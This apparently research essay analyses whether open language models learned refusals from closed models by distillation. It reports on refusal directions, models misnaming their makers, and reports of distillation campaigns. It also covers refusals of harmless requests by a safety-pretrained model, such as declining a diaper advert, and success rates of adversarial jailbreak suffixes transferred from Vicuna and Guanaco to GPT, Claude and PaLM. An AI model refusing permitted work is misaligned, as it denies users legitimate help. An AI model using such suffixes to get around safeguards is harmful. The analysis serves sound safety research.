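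Filtering web text for safety could make a model more likely to refuse, even though it adds no refusals to the text. Suppose that in the raw text, 10% of harmful requests are refused and 90% are answered. If a filter deletes 80% of the documents with answers but keeps all the refusals, 18 answers remain for every 10 refusals, and the refusal rate rises from 10% to about 36%. Two companies that filter for safety would both push their models towards refusing, even if neither had any text from the other's chatbot.

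The commenter first guessed that filtering explained the refusals better than ChatGPT text did. They withdrew the comment after thinking about LLaMA 1, but still found it plausible that both filtering and ChatGPT text contributed to the refusals of newer base models.

Synthetic pretraining text is harder to classify. If Alibaba trains a new Qwen on text from an older Qwen, the new model can learn the older one's refusals, some of which may have come from ChatGPT. In that case, Alibaba would pass on a closed model's refusals without directly using any closed model's output.

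One of the post's researchers responded to the doubts by testing Pythia 12B, an older open model trained on the Pile, a public dataset from 2020. It refused 13% of harmful requests with plain labels for the user and the assistant, and 100% with Vicuna's system prompt. The Pile predates ChatGPT, so the system prompt's description of a polite AI assistant must have evoked older ideas of how assistants behave. Another commenter remarked that a base model would probably portray a "henchman" with fewer scruples than an "assistant".

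The 100% figure needs some caution because many of these replies were incompetent refusals, and the comment gives no rate for harmless requests with the same system prompt. Pythia might have claimed it couldn't do those either. Arthur Conmy, one of the post's researchers, guessed that base models refuse so much because sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are very common online, where people write them for reasons unrelated to harm. His guess explains incompetent refusals better than it explains why the base models refused 48% of harmful requests but only 3% of harmless ones.

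### Developers who add refusals on purpose

Some developers now deliberately include refusals in pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset of dialogues that language models wrote from harmful web pages. In each dialogue, one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. The speakers often have names or occupations instead of the labels "user" and "assistant", which should make what a model learns less dependent on those labels. A model pretrained on these dialogues therefore learns from another model's refusals before fine-tuning begins.

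*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested whether safety text added during pretraining changes the base model itself. On one jailbreak test, the attack success rate was 9.89% for an ordinary base model, 2.92% for a base model whose pretraining included passages reflecting on safety, and 1.01% for a variant of the same method.

Pretraining can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* describes two such mistakes by SafeLM, a model pretrained for safety. It declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, calling the style inappropriate, and it declined to design a diaper advertisement because it wouldn't help with anything about children's products. If two models shared mistakes this odd, a common source of training text would explain them much better than a common understanding of harm would.

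### Representing harm and acting on it

Arditi and colleagues reached a different conclusion in an appendix to their paper on the refusal direction, writing that base models do not refuse harmful requests. But they gave the models instructions without the labels that make a prompt look like a conversation with an assistant, and a base model given only a question is likely to respond with another question.

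Arditi and colleagues tested whether the chat model's refusal direction already existed in the base model. For four pairs of base and chat models, they recorded the activations at the end of 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed how closely these aligned with the chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They inferred that fine-tuning reuses a direction the base model already has.

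This is good evidence that base models represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but it doesn't show that they use this representation to refuse. The direction might represent harm or danger in the base model, and fine-tuning might then connect it to refusal.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction from each base model and tested whether it controlled refusal in the corresponding chat model. It should do so if fine-tuning had only strengthened the base model's existing refusal mechanism.

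| Chat model | Harmful requests refused | After erasing its own direction | After erasing the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% |

*From Du and colleagues, with 100 harmful prompts per model.*

Erasing the base model's refusal direction from the Llama and Gemma chat models left most refusals in place. Adding it also had little effect. Llama then refused 8% of harmless requests and Gemma 9%, compared with 100% and 75% when each chat model's own direction was added. Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version has limited use afterwards. They include Qwen in that conclusion, but erasing the base direction cut Qwen's refusals from 85% to 13%, which suggests that the base direction was still useful in that model.

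The result for Gemma may be compatible with *Base LLMs refuse too*, which found that Gemma's base and chat models share a mechanism. That paper tested the chat model's direction in the base model, whereas this result comes from testing the base model's direction in the chat model. The first can work even if the second fails, for instance because the base model's average difference between harmful and harmless prompts includes a lot that is unrelated to refusing. In Llama 3.1, erasing the base direction only lowered the base model's own refusals of harmful requests from 21% to 17%, so its failure to stop the chat model's refusals is weak evidence of what fine-tuning changed. Adding the direction provides better evidence. It raised the base model's refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, but the chat model's only to 8%, which suggests that fine-tuning changed the mechanism.

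If LLaMA 1's odd results came mainly from a lack of ChatGPT text, Llama 3.1 should have looked more like Qwen and Gemma, because its pretraining text runs to the end of 2023 and could have included a year of ChatGPT's refusals. But its base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, compared with about half for LLaMA 1, and erasing the base direction did not stop the refusals in either model. The two studies used different harmful prompts, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

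### Where this leaves inheritance

The refusals of LLaMA 1 and Pythia rule out the claim that open models refuse only because they learned to from closed ones. But the distillation explanation is about why open and closed models refuse in similar ways, and LLaMA 1's blunt replies did not sound much like ChatGPT's. For models trained on newer text, a refusal in a chatbot's style is some evidence that the training data included chatbot output, since people rarely write "As an AI language model" about themselves. The style doesn't show which chatbot produced the output, or whether it came from the open web or from a developer's synthetic data.

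These experiments provide even less evidence about the refusal boundary. They compared requests that almost anyone would call harmful with everyday tasks, and any two models that refuse at all will mostly refuse the same ones. None of the experiments tested whether a base model and a closed model refuse the same borderline requests, where copying would be easier to see.

Refusals in base models don't clearly support the convergence explanation either, because two companies that train on the same crawl have not trained on independent text, even if neither queried the other's model. The stronger form of the explanation requires evidence of similar mechanisms in models that learned from different text. The finding that refusal directions transfer between model families isn't such evidence if the families trained on mostly the same web pages.

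Closed models also train on web text, so Claude could have picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals in the same way as Llama. This exposure during pretraining would make it harder to detect distillation by comparing open models fine-tuned on more and fewer chatbot answers, because even a model fine-tuned on none might have been pretrained on many. Training a new model only on text from before 2022 would remove that exposure.

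## Which open models were trained on closed models' outputs

Testing the distillation explanation requires knowing which open models were trained on which closed models' outputs, and few developers publish that information. Outsiders must infer it from the models' outputs and from what the owners of closed models report about their customers.

### What developers disclose

A developer's own statement is the best evidence, because the developer knows what it put into the training data. The developers of Alpaca and Vicuna named the closed models whose outputs they used, so both are convenient test cases. Microsoft's open model Phi-4 is another fairly clear case. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes it as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT.

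Companies have good reason not to disclose other cases, since training on a rival's outputs can break the rival's terms of service. Some admissions come only under pressure, as when Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier models need only one text*).

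Even a candid developer may not know how much of a model's training data came from closed models, because developers can't easily tell how much of a web crawl was written by ChatGPT.

### Models that name the wrong maker

Some models name another company when asked who built them. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found this in 11 of 41 commercially available models in January 2026. Five of the 11 named OpenAI. Six never named the right developer, however the researchers asked, while three corrected themselves when the researchers told them whose model they were. Zheng and colleagues attribute the persistent cases to training on leading models' outputs, but they did not examine any training data.

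*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found false identities at nearly the same rate but attributed them to hallucination. The researchers asked 27 models 77 questions about identity, and seven gave wrong answers about themselves. They then compared the models' writing on ordinary questions, using measures such as how often each part of speech appeared. The confused models wrote differently enough for the researchers to rule out one being a copy of another.

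That comparison is good evidence against rebranding, in which a company sells ChatGPT under a new name. It is much weaker evidence against distillation, because a model could learn to write "I am ChatGPT" from a few thousand conversations and still have its own grammatical patterns.

Hallucination and learning from web text are also hard to separate. When asked who made it, a language model produces an answer that its training made likely, and "OpenAI" is a likely answer if most of the chatbot conversations in its training text came from ChatGPT. Li, Zhuang and colleagues collected cases of mistaken identity that can be explained without secret training on another model's outputs. GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3, probably because the older name appeared so often in its training text. Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Baidu's chatbot Wenxin when users asked in Chinese, which Chinese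 web pages could explain without Google having queried Baidu's model.

A model's correct answer about who developed it is also weak evidence of what it was trained on. iFlytek, a Chinese company, faced accusations of copying after its chatbot Spark appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer. By the time Li, Zhuang and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every identity question with the same correct introduction. The company had fixed that answer, so it doesn't show what else the model had learned.

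Lee and colleagues measured how easily fine-tuning removes false identities. They used an automated jailbreaking tool to question models about their makers and counted how often a model identified itself as another known system.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
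| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

*Share of attempts that produced a false identity, from Lee and colleagues.*

Lee and colleagues conclude from these numbers that base models are more distilled than chat models. But each chat model started as the base model beside it, so it has been exposed to at least as much of other companies' text. Fine-tuning must have hidden the evidence of that exposure. There is a similar problem with Phi-4, which is known to have been trained on GPT's outputs but did not get the highest score because it mostly named Microsoft, or a collaboration between Microsoft and OpenAI.

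The jailbreak prompts may also cause some of the false identities by suggesting a name to the model. DeepSeek-V3 gave a false identity in 25% of attempts, but in only 7% under a stricter rule that excluded prompts containing identity-related words. However, the rate would also fall simply because fewer prompts qualify under the stricter rule.

### How similar the answers are

The second measure in Lee and colleagues' paper is how closely each model's answers resemble GPT-4o's. A judge model scored the similarity in style, logic and content from 1 to 5. The prompts covered general questions, mathematics and ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

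| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| An earlier version of GPT-4o | 4.24 |
| Qwen-Max-0919 | 4.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 |

*Average scores for selected models, from Lee and colleagues.*

The paper concludes that most well-known models are heavily distilled, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data, and its similarity score rose with each pass through the data. This shows that copying raises the score, but not that a high score implies copying, because two good answers to a mathematics problem will look alike whoever wrote them.

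The paper's results on DeepSeek's R1 models are a better test because the teacher model is known. DeepSeek trained all of R1's students on the same kind of data, yet their similarity to R1 on mathematics ranged from 3.24 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama student to 3.78 for the 70-billion-parameter one. That range is about as wide as the gap between Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-Max in the table above. A half-point difference may therefore reflect a model's size or ability as much as its exposure to another model's outputs.

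The measure also doesn't reliably show an outsider which model was the teacher. The larger Llama student scored 3.78 against its teacher, R1, and 3.76 against OpenAI's o1-preview. R1's answers already closely resembled o1-preview's, so a student of one would resemble the other.

### Did Qwen-Max absorb Claude's safety training?

Lee and colleagues write that Qwen-Max-0919, a closed Alibaba model, "has significantly absorbed Claude's safety alignment mechanisms". If they are right, one company's safety training has passed into another company's model.

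The evidence comes from the identity test, in which Qwen-Max gave a false identity in 25% of attempts. Of those replies, 32% referred to Claude, or roughly 8% of all attempts. In these replies, the model first declined to play a role and then identified itself as Claude. The wording of the paper's example is very close to that of a reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The open Qwen 2.5 models mostly named GPT instead.

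This is decent evidence that Qwen-Max was trained on some text from Claude. Chance or general confusion might produce Claude's name, but would be less likely to produce both the name and Claude's way of turning down a role.

The Qwen-Max result is poor evidence that training on closed models' outputs explains why open and closed models refuse similarly. The researchers looked at one kind of refusal, which a model could learn as a stock phrase. They did not compare which harmful requests Qwen-Max and Claude decline, so the data provide almost no evidence about whether the two models refuse the same requests. They also could not test for a shared mechanism. Researchers can use an open model's refusal direction to help identify its origins, but nobody outside Alibaba can compute one for Qwen-Max. The similarity scores also put Qwen-Max closer to GPT-4o than any other company's model in the test,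 which fits poorly with the idea that Claude in particular shaped its behavior.

### Naming the author of a text

A newer method asks a strong language model to guess which model wrote a given text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, 25 of each. Five detector models then guessed the source of each text without a list of candidates.

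The three best detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did much worse on the other eight companies, where even Fable 5.2 was right only 35% of the time. All three wrongly attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and by GLM-5.3 from Z.AI (Zhipu). They attributed most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, xAI's Grok 4.7 and two recent MiniMax models to GPT.

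A detector that doesn't recognize a model may just fall back on a famous name. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the open-model texts that the detectors attributed to Claude. They argue that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are different, and they have several reasons:

- Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3, so it could recognize a Kimi model.
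- When the detectors explained their guesses, they cited habits that they also found in Claude's writing, such as dry wit. They found these habits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models.
- A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shifts, even after the researchers removed features that recent models share.

The second reason matters because two of the detectors distinguish between models less well than the main result suggests. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon had already attributed 88% and 93% of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude, though they found far fewer of Claude's habits in them. Their attributions alone would not have shown that anything changed with K3.

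This is the strongest evidence from outputs that particular open models learned from a particular closed one, but the test used no refusals. A model can pick up Claude's prose style from thousands of essays that contain no harmful requests. The result therefore makes Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 good models to test for Claude-like refusals, but it doesn't show that they have any.

### What providers can see in their logs

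The owner of a closed model has usage records that outsiders lack. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and other technical records. It says that details attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

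Other companies reported similar activity. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically harvested outputs. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

Logs record who asked a model for what and what it answered, but not what the customer then did with the answers. The customer might discard most of them, or use them in a way that passes on little text. For instance, Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's model would then train on answers that Claude had scored but not necessarily written. It might learn to refuse because Claude gave refusals high marks, but it wouldn't necessarily learn Claude's phrases.

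The number of queries is also a poor guide to how closely a model resembles the one queried. MiniMax made by far the most queries to Claude in Anthropic's account, yet the detectors in Desai and colleagues' study attributed most texts by the later MiniMax M3 to GPT. The two findings are compatible. Anthropic says MiniMax was after coding and tool use, and training on those outputs would have little effect on how a model writes a short story. It might have equally little effect on how the model refuses.

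### The US government's list

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies also say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

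Some entries are specific enough to compare with other evidence. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which fits the detectors' results on K3's style. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also mentions one illicit distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models, but its summary doesn't name the company. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o, but the style evidence doesn't support this, since the two detectors with reported results for K2 mostly classified its outputs as Claude's.

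According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1, so at least one entry can't be right as written. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 also came out after the period they give. Anyone using the list to decide which closed model an open one should resemble would have to check the dates first.

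These sources are also not fully independent. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities, so the agencies may be repeating some of what the companies told them.

### The accusers' interests and the denials

Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In its report, it argues that people wrongly take Chinese companies' rapid progress as a sign that the restrictions have failed, when the progress depends partly on copying American models. A large copying campaign therefore helps its case. It is also awkward for the company to complain about others using its text, since it agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over books used in its own training, as Fortune (2026) noted.

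The US government has interests of its own. The White House made a similar accusation in an April 2026 memo, a month before President Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Outsiders cannot inspect the account records, though none of this makes them false.

PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander". This general denial doesn't help establish what any one company trained on.

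Companies' own answers have been more informative. Li, Zhuang and colleagues recount that when iFlytek faced questions about Spark, it denied copying ChatGPT and attributed the resemblance to widely used public datasets containing OpenAI links. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek similarly said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs when pretraining the base model, but that some of the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

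Both answers deny a deliberate campaign but allow that closed models' outputs may have entered the training data from the web. Whether the collection was deliberate matters a great deal for assigning blame but less for explaining similar refusals, because a model can learn a refusal from a scraped web page as well as from outputs collected through a fraudulent account.

### Text from open models travels too

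Developers also train on text from open models. DeepSeek, for example, trained other models on R1's outputs. The NSA, CISA and FBI include GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download, among the models that Moonshot distilled.

This makes it harder to trace which models a model learned from. If Kimi K3 did learn from Claude, a developer who trains on Kimi K3's answers could pick up some of Claude's habits without querying Claude. Anthropic would have no record of it, and other companies might not either, because a developer can run a downloaded model on its own computers.

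Musk's testimony about xAI and the evidence on Qwen-Max suggest that some closed models were also trained on other models' outputs. An open and a closed model may therefore refuse in similar ways because both were trained on a third model's outputs. A comparison that assumes only open models were trained this way would miss that possibility.

### How much, when, and how many refusals

For most open models, the available evidence shows at best that the model probably trained on some text from a closed model such as Claude. Checking whether open models resemble a closed model more when they train on more of its text requires knowing how much they used, and hardly anyone outside the companies can say whether a given model trained on ten thousand or ten million of Claude's answers.

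Dates matter because closed models change how they refuse, as OpenAI's did with GPT-5. Providers may also change their answers to hinder copying. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering replies to suspected distillers, and Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for unauthorized training. A student model could then have learned from replies that ordinary users and researchers comparing the two models never see.

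The biggest gap is that Anthropic's report doesn't include the number of refusals, which Anthropic could estimate from its own logs. If 1% of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges ended in a refusal, Moonshot would have collected 34,000 examples of Claude refusing, but if only 0.01% did, it would have 340.

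## Jailbreak transfer from a model trained on ChatGPT conversations

If the distillation explanation is right, jailbreaks found on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, should work better on OpenAI's models than on other companies'. This idea comes from Zou and colleagues, who tested jailbreaks found on Vicuna against five closed models in 2023.

### The experiment

The jailbreaks were suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless text that a program finds and that go at the end of a request. Zou and colleagues found two suffixes using the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third using both Vicunas together with two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They tested the suffixes on 388 harmful requests not used in the search. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to fulfill the request.

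| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix found on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco (only one) | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

*Attack success rates on 388 harmful requests, from Zou and colleagues. "Claude 1" is the model Claude Instant 1, and PaLM-2 is a Google model.*

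The often-cited high success rates are for combined suffixes, which the paper's table shows were found using Guanaco as well as Vicuna. The paper's text attributes these rates to suffixes found on Vicuna alone, and its figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, are slightly higher than the table's. An explanation based on Vicuna's training should be judged by the results for suffixes that came only from Vicuna.

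### Why Vicuna's training might matter

The attack succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and hardly ever on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues warned that these results might not mean newer models are harder to attack, because Vicuna was trained on GPT-3.5's answers. Research on image classifiers had found that attacks often transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. Vicuna is in some sense a distilled GPT-3.5, so the attack might have worked unusually well on OpenAI's models.

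The comparison with image classifiers doesn't fully explain the transfer, though. Vicuna learned from ordinary conversations, which would have taught it very little directly about how ChatGPT responds to strings of nonsense. The conjecture requires that learning ChatGPT's ordinary answers also made Vicuna process unusual inputs in a similar way. That's possible, but a student model can match its teacher's answers to everyday questions without matching its responses to other inputs.

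Zou and colleagues also offered a different explanation, that some transfer might be expected between language models trained on similar sources. Their suffixes had some success on Google's Bard and on Claude, which were probably built very differently from Vicuna. One theory of transfer in image classifiers is that separately trained models learn the same features, which predict the right label but are easy to disturb. That would produce transfer without any copying, as the convergence explanation requires.

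Zou and colleagues proposed testing this by making similar distilled versions of Claude, GPT-4 and other models, and checking whether attacks found on each one worked better on the model it was distilled from.

### How well the conjecture fits the table

The suffixes found on Vicuna worked on about a third of requests to either GPT model but on almost none to either Claude model, as the conjecture predicts. Anthropic's filtering probably doesn't explain the difference. Zou and colleagues noticed a content filter in Claude's chat interface but not in its API, the service developers use. They fixed Claude's sampling settings for the experiment, which suggests they used the API.

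The results for the two GPT models support this explanation less clearly. Vicuna was trained on GPT-3.5's outputs, so the suffixes should have worked better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, but the success rates are almost identical. However, GPT-4 already answered more of the requests without a suffix. The suffixes raised the rate by 32.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 26.5 for GPT-4, a small difference in the predicted direction. Since both models come from OpenAI, they may also share enough training data for an attack that works on one to work on the other.

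PaLM-2 is a possible counterexample, but its success rate isn't directly comparable with the others. The Vicuna suffixes worked on it almost as often as on GPT-3.5, though it isn't known to have been Vicuna's teacher. Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies per request from PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of them complied, but they sampled only one reply per request from the GPT and Claude models, with settings meant to make the replies repeatable.

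How much could the extra tries have helped? If PaLM-2 complies with a request with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance that it complies at least once in eight is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

If every request has the same chance of success on each try, a success rate of 31.7% over eight tries corresponds to about 4.7% on a single try. At the other extreme, PaLM-2 might always comply with the same 31.7% of requests and always refuse the rest, in which case the extra tries made no difference. Its single-try rate could therefore be close to Claude 1's 2.6% or close to GPT-3.5's 34.3%. Without the replies to each try, the PaLM-2 result isn't evidence for or against the conjecture.

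The combined suffixes give less support to the conjecture that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations helped the attacks transfer to OpenAI's models. At least one of the four suffixes worked on 47.9% of requests to Claude 1 and 46.9% of requests to GPT-4, so GPT-4 was not an easier target than Claude 1 when the attacker could try several suffixes.

### What changed when Guanaco joined the search

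The suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco together worked on 37.6% of requests to Claude 1, 35.0 percentage points more than the two suffixes found on Vicuna alone. The success rate also rose by 13.1 points on GPT-3.5, 4.4 on PaLM-2 and 1.8 on Claude 2, but fell by 5.4 on GPT-4. So Claude 1 had resisted the Vicuna suffixes but wasn't resistant to this kind of attack in general.

This would be strong evidence for the distillation explanation if Guanaco had learned from Claude's answers, but its developers trained it on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. According to *QLoRA* (2023), the paper that introduced Guanaco, OASST1's guidelines explicitly forbade volunteers from using GPT models.

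Some ChatGPT text may have got into Guanaco's training data anyway. When asked for the time, Guanaco replied that "as an AI language model" it had no access to real-time information, which sounds a lot like ChatGPT. Guanaco started from LLaMA 1, whose web text predates ChatGPT, so it probably picked up the phrase from volunteers who had imitated ChatGPT or pasted in its answers. This might help explain the increase for GPT-3.5, but not why Claude 1's increase was by far the largest.

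A simpler explanation is that a suffix has to be more general to work on models with different fine-tuning. Vicuna and Guanaco were both LLaMA models, but Vicuna was fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers and Guanaco mostly on answers written by people. A suffix that works on both is less likely to depend on a quirk of either. This fits the increase in success rate on Claude 1 well, but not the decrease on GPT-4.

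Chance also matters, because the comparison involves only three suffixes. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated part of the original experiment and found three suffixes on each of two models. The suffixes found on Vicuna 7B worked on an average of 75.8% of new requests to that model, with a standard deviation of 20.8 points. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the average was 38.0% and the standard deviation was 19.8 points. If success varies this much on the model used for the search, a 13-point increase on GPT-3.5 could easily be luck. The 35-point increase on Claude 1 is harder to attribute to luck, but I wouldn't conclude much from a single suffix.

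### Suffixes found on models trained on Claude's answers

Zou and colleagues also compared suffixes found on different sets of open models. The suffix found on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success rate across a group of closed models. At first sight, this comparison resembles the test they proposed.

However, the average doesn't show whether the suffix worked especially well on Claude. With five target models, a 20-point increase on one Claude model alone would raise the average by 4 points, and so would a 4-point increase on every model. An increase only on Claude would support the distillation explanation, but an increase on every model would suggest that suffixes found on the Claude-trained models transferred better for some other reason. For example, those models might have been harder to attack, so that only a fairly general suffix worked on them.

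The distillation explanation also predicts that suffixes from Claude-trained models will do worse on GPT models than suffixes from Vicuna. It makes no clear prediction about the average success rate over both companies' models. Testing the explanation would require separate success rates for each closed model, ideally with several student models that differ only in their teacher. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) later reported a controlled distillation experiment.

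### A student that refused like its teacher

Meade and colleagues ran a test similar to the proposed one, using an open teacher. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on prompts from ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's conversations, but with answers written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The student and teacher therefore shared both a base model and a way of answering.

The student learned to refuse very well. Averaged over five sets of harmful requests, it gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 0% for its teacher. The same base model fine-tuned on LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen general examples, gave harmful answers 63.2% of the time. Both fine-tuned models used the same chat format and system prompt, so most of the student's refusals probably came from training on the teacher's answers. This is a much clearer case of inherited refusal than that of the o1-mini students, which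 started as chat models and became less safe.

But the model trained on ChatGPT conversations didn't acquire ChatGPT's resistance to attack. The researchers could quickly find suffixes that worked on it, while Llama 2 7B Chat was much harder to attack. They found that other models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were also easy to attack. Models that had also been trained on preferences, meaning judgements about which of two answers is better, were much more resistant.

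Meade and colleagues then tried suffixes from 21 models or groups of models, including this student, on Llama 2 7B Chat, and almost none worked. So jailbreaks found on a student can fail on its teacher even when the two share a base model and refuse nearly the same harmful requests.

This is the best evidence here against a simple version of the distillation explanation, but the teacher, Llama 2 7B Chat, was an unusually hard target. Even suffixes found directly on it had mixed results, and a suffix can transfer only if the target is vulnerable to it, however closely the source model resembles the target. GPT-3.5 was easier to attack, so Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations might still have helped suffixes transfer to it.

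### Why a failed transfer is weak evidence

In their wider study, Meade and colleagues tested 13 open models. They again used Vicuna and Guanaco to find suffixes, three for each group of source models, and measured how much the suffixes increased the share of harmful answers. The average increase was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling.

Suffixes didn't transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat either, though Meta built both with much the same data and training. Since transfer can fail between such closely related models, its failure between Vicuna and Claude is only weak evidence that their refusals have different origins.

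Jailbreaks from Vicuna did not consistently transfer better to models trained on ChatGPT's outputs, either. The suffixes had some success on MPT-7B-Chat but failed on OpenChat 3.5, although the developers of both models had used ChatGPT conversations in fine-tuning. Suffixes found on Vicuna alone also worked on Guanaco 7B, which was fine-tuned mostly on human answers. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in their base models as well as their fine-tuning data.

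The original results may still have been correct. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result because OpenAI could have patched its models or added filters without telling anyone. Zou and colleagues had also warned the companies before publishing, which gave OpenAI time to respond. The journal version of Meade and colleagues' paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), softened "not universal" to "not consistently transferable", which is closer to what they found.

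### Transfer from Llama 2 and Llama 3

A jailbreak apparently doesn't have to come from a model trained on ChatGPT's answers to work on GPT-3.5. In the 2024 workshop paper *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, the best of 50 suffixes found on Llama 2 worked on 50% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 2's pretraining text predates ChatGPT, and its chat version isn't known to have been trained on ChatGPT's answers. This isn't proof, because outsiders can't inspect all of its fine-tuning data.

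Llama 2's 50% also doesn't show that it is a better source than Vicuna, whose suffixes reached 34.3% on GPT-3.5, because the Llama 2 figure is the best result from 50 suffixes and the Vicuna figure is the better of two. Choosing the best of many can make a large difference. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a fuller version of the work, reports that fewer than 10% of suffixes worked broadly across requests and models. For one Mistral model, the highest transfer rate was 22% when each suffix was used only on the request for which the program had found it, and 82% when the best suffix was used on every request.

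Huang and colleagues also used Llama 3 as a source. Suffixes like those of Zou and colleagues reached 20% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2% on GPT-4o and 0% on GPT-4. Other automated attacks, also developed on Llama 3, reached between 22% and 76% on GPT-4o. Because the two models were the same throughout, the difference must come from the attacks, and the 2% figure alone is weak evidence that Llama 3 and GPT-4o refuse by quite different mechanisms.

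A single transfer rate is a poor measure of how similar two models are. It depends on the attack, the number of suffixes tried, how easy the target is to jailbreak, and what the models have in common. To find the effect of a shared teacher, researchers would have to hold the other factors fixed. The original experiment couldn't do that because Vicuna was the only model trained on a known closed model's outputs for which it reported separate results on each target.

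### Closed models in 2026

Attacks developed on open models still work on some closed ones. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 74.3% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. That is a small, older model, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to the flagship models of late 2026.

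## What happens to transfer when a model is trained on another's harmless answers

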